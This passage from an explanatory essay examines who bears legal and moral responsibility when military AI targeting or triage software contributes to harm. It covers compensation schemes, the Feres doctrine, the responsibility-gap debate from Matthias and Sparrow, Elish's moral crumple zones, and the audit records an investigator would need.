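Voluntary payments are the more common result. After the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice. In a 1996 settlement, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the families of the Iranians who died, without admitting liability. Most bereaved families have no government pursuing such a case. In the 2020 defence act, Congress let the Pentagon spend up to $3 million a year on payments to civilians harmed in its operations. The Pentagon makes these payments at its discretion, to express sympathy without admitting fault.

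At the rate paid after Kunduz, the families of the 23 people in the market would receive $138,000 in total. The Pentagon can pay quickly and without a trial, which matters to someone who has lost the family's only income. But an offer without an explanation doesn't tell the relatives what happened, and the Pentagon can refuse to make any offer.

### When the bad advice is medical

Suppose an AI system at a military hospital ranks a wounded soldier as a low priority for surgery. The doctor accepts the ranking, the operation comes too late, and the soldier loses a leg. A civilian patient could sue the hospital, but the soldier cannot because of the *Feres* doctrine, a 1950 Supreme Court ruling that bars service members from suing the federal government for injuries connected with their service. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. troops may sue military contractors for their injuries, Supreme Court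 rules* (2026) notes that Justice Thomas has objected to this bar, including in cases about medical treatment, but *Hencely* left it in place.

Congress created a partial alternative in the 2020 defence act. Under section 2733a of Title 10 of the US Code, a service member can ask the Pentagon itself to pay for medical malpractice. The steps are as follows:

1. The member, or a representative, files a claim within two years.
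2. The claim must concern a negligent or wrongful act by a Defense Department health-care provider at one of the military hospitals or clinics that the law covers.
3. Pentagon officials decide whether the provider fell below the professional standard and whether this caused the harm.
4. If they accept the claim, the Pentagon pays the first $100,000 and the Treasury pays any amount above that.
5. A member who disagrees can appeal inside the Pentagon, but normally cannot take the decision to court.

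The law requires a provider to have been at fault, so a software error alone is not enough for the soldier's claim to succeed. The soldier would have to show that a competent doctor would have questioned the ranking, perhaps because the chart showed falling blood pressure. If the ranking looked reasonable, the Pentagon could reject the claim even though the software was wrong.

The process also leaves out care given in places such as field aid stations. Developers are building triage systems for those places, where a medic has the least time to question a recommendation. A soldier harmed there would still have disability benefits, which do not depend on fault.

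After *Hencely*, the same soldier may be able to sue the software company before a jury, while Pentagon officials still decide the claim against the military. That gives the soldier's lawyers a reason to focus on the software, even if the doctor made the worse mistake. The results of such lawsuits could easily give a distorted picture of how often AI causes medical harm.

### The responsibility-gap argument

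Some philosophers argue that the trouble with AI goes deeper than gaps in liability law. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could know and control how it would behave.
2. A machine that learns changes its behaviour in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict.
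3. For some of the harm it does, therefore, nobody had enough control.
4. So there are harms for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible.

Robert Sparrow applied this kind of reasoning to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). His argument adds a moral condition on fighting wars:

1. It is wrong to kill in war unless someone can justly take responsibility for the deaths.
2. The candidates for a death caused by an autonomous weapon are its programmer, the commander who used it and the machine.
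3. The programmer is not responsible for choices that nobody could have foreseen, especially after disclosing the limits of the system.
4. The commander is not responsible for choices that the machine made by itself.
5. The machine cannot be responsible, because it cannot suffer punishment.
6. So it is wrong to use such weapons.

The fourth step of this argument does not seem to apply to decision-support software, because a commander approves each attack. But Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026), by the researcher Khyati Singh, argues that approval is not control if the person lacks the time or information to challenge the software. Singh proposes three tests. The operator must be able to explain why the system made its recommendation and where it tends to fail, have enough time for a real legal assessment, and be free to reject the recommendation. The analyst in the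 market case may pass the third test but does badly on the first two.

This is a good objection to calling every approval meaningful, but it does not establish a responsibility gap. If an analyst had 40 seconds to review a recommendation, someone decided that was enough. The officers who set the pace, chose the software and wrote the procedure had time to think and could have foreseen the results.

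The main reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that people who field or approve a system accept its risks. A commander who fires artillery knows that some shells will miss, and nobody thinks this creates a responsibility gap. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens went further in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), proposing that a senior person could agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Drinkall gives the main reply some empirical support. Language models differed so much in how often they chose civilian targets that choosing a model also means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept.

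Sparrow anticipated the comparison with artillery. He answered that a shell makes no choices, and that blaming the commander becomes less fair as the machine's choices become more its own. His argument has some merit. Agreeing in advance to take the blame does not make a person guilty, and a criminal court should not convict a general for an error that no reasonable care could have prevented. But the general can still be required to explain the decision, give up the command or resign, and the state can pay compensation. If the general accepted an error rate that was plainly too high, the general is also at fault in the ordinary sense.

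The market strike would be a poor example of a responsibility gap because nothing about it was unpredictable. The record was old, the software repeated it, and a paper file would have led to the same attack. The Prindle Institute (2026), an American ethics centre, uses the related term "accountability gap" for cases where it is unclear who is responsible, and suggests that many small errors could have combined to create one at Minab. Political theorists called this the problem of many hands long before anyone used AI for targeting. Better records can reduce the problem by showing who did what, but they could not close the gap Matthias described, where an investigator knows everything that happened and still finds nobody who had enough control to be held responsible.

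### When blame falls on the nearest operator

Investigators may find no one responsible, or they may settle on the wrong person. In her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the operator can absorb the blame and so protect the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' poor flying, although they had to take over a confusing aircraft at short notice, after years in which automation had done most of the flying.

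In the market case, the analyst is in that position. The log shows who clicked and when. It probably doesn't show the meeting a year earlier at which officers decided to put the record's date on a second screen, or the budget that left out money to update the database. An inquiry that follows the easiest evidence will find the analyst first and may stop there, in which case the military would retrain one person and leave the screen unchanged.

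Blame does not always fall on the most junior person. A general was disciplined after Kunduz. Some operators are careless even with good equipment and plenty of time, and the idea that junior people take the blame should not excuse them. A helpful check, used by aviation safety investigators, is to ask whether other competent people with the same screen, training and workload would probably have made the same mistake. If nine out of ten analysts would have approved the market as a target, disciplining the tenth will not prevent another strike. But the analyst bears some responsibility if nine out of ten would have opened the second screen.

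### Records an investigator would need

An investigator can apply these tests only with evidence of what each person saw and did. The Senate's draft defence bill would require systems to keep their target-selection data and logic, which would provide some of that evidence but not enough for a full investigation.

| Record | What it should contain | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Data version | The entry exactly as it stood, its date, who last changed it, and any newer information held elsewhere | Whether the people who kept the data failed to correct it |
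| Output | The software version, its settings, the proposal, its rank and any score | Whether the software found the target or only repeated an old entry |
| Warnings | Each alert, which screen showed it, and who opened or dismissed it | Whether anyone knew of the risk, which separates recklessness from carelessness |
| Time spent | When each person opened the file, what they looked at, and how many other files they had that day | Whether the analyst was careless or the workload was impossible |
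| Approver | The name and authority of the person, what the briefing contained, and exactly what they approved | Who made the decision, and on what information |
| Instructions | Procedures, deadlines, training records and staffing | Whether senior officers made the mistake likely |
| Contract | The specifications, test results and known defects that the supplier reported | Whether *Boyle* protects the supplier |

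The log of warnings is probably the most valuable record for a criminal case. If it shows that an alert reading "record over five years old" appeared beside the market on screen and that the commander closed it, then the commander knew of a specific risk, and a recklessness charge becomes plausible. If it instead shows that an officer had switched off all age alerts two months earlier because they slowed the staff down, the commander's legal position improves and that officer's gets much worse. Without the log, an outsider would see only an old record and a destroyed market in either case.

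Review times can be misleading. Forty seconds may be enough for someone who studied the same building the day before, and an analyst who leaves a file open during lunch will appear thorough. Staff who know the system is timing them may also open extra screens without reading them. A record of what someone consulted, combined with a short written reason for the decision, is harder to fake than a long review time.

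The records also have to be preserved intact. Bo suggests audit trails based on blockchain, which links entries so that later changes become obvious. This can show that someone altered an entry, but not that the original entry was true. A simpler protection is to send a copy immediately to an office outside the chain of command, such as an inspector general. Because the logs would be valuable to an enemy, there is good reason to classify them, but commanders should not use that risk to withhold them from investigators with the right clearance.
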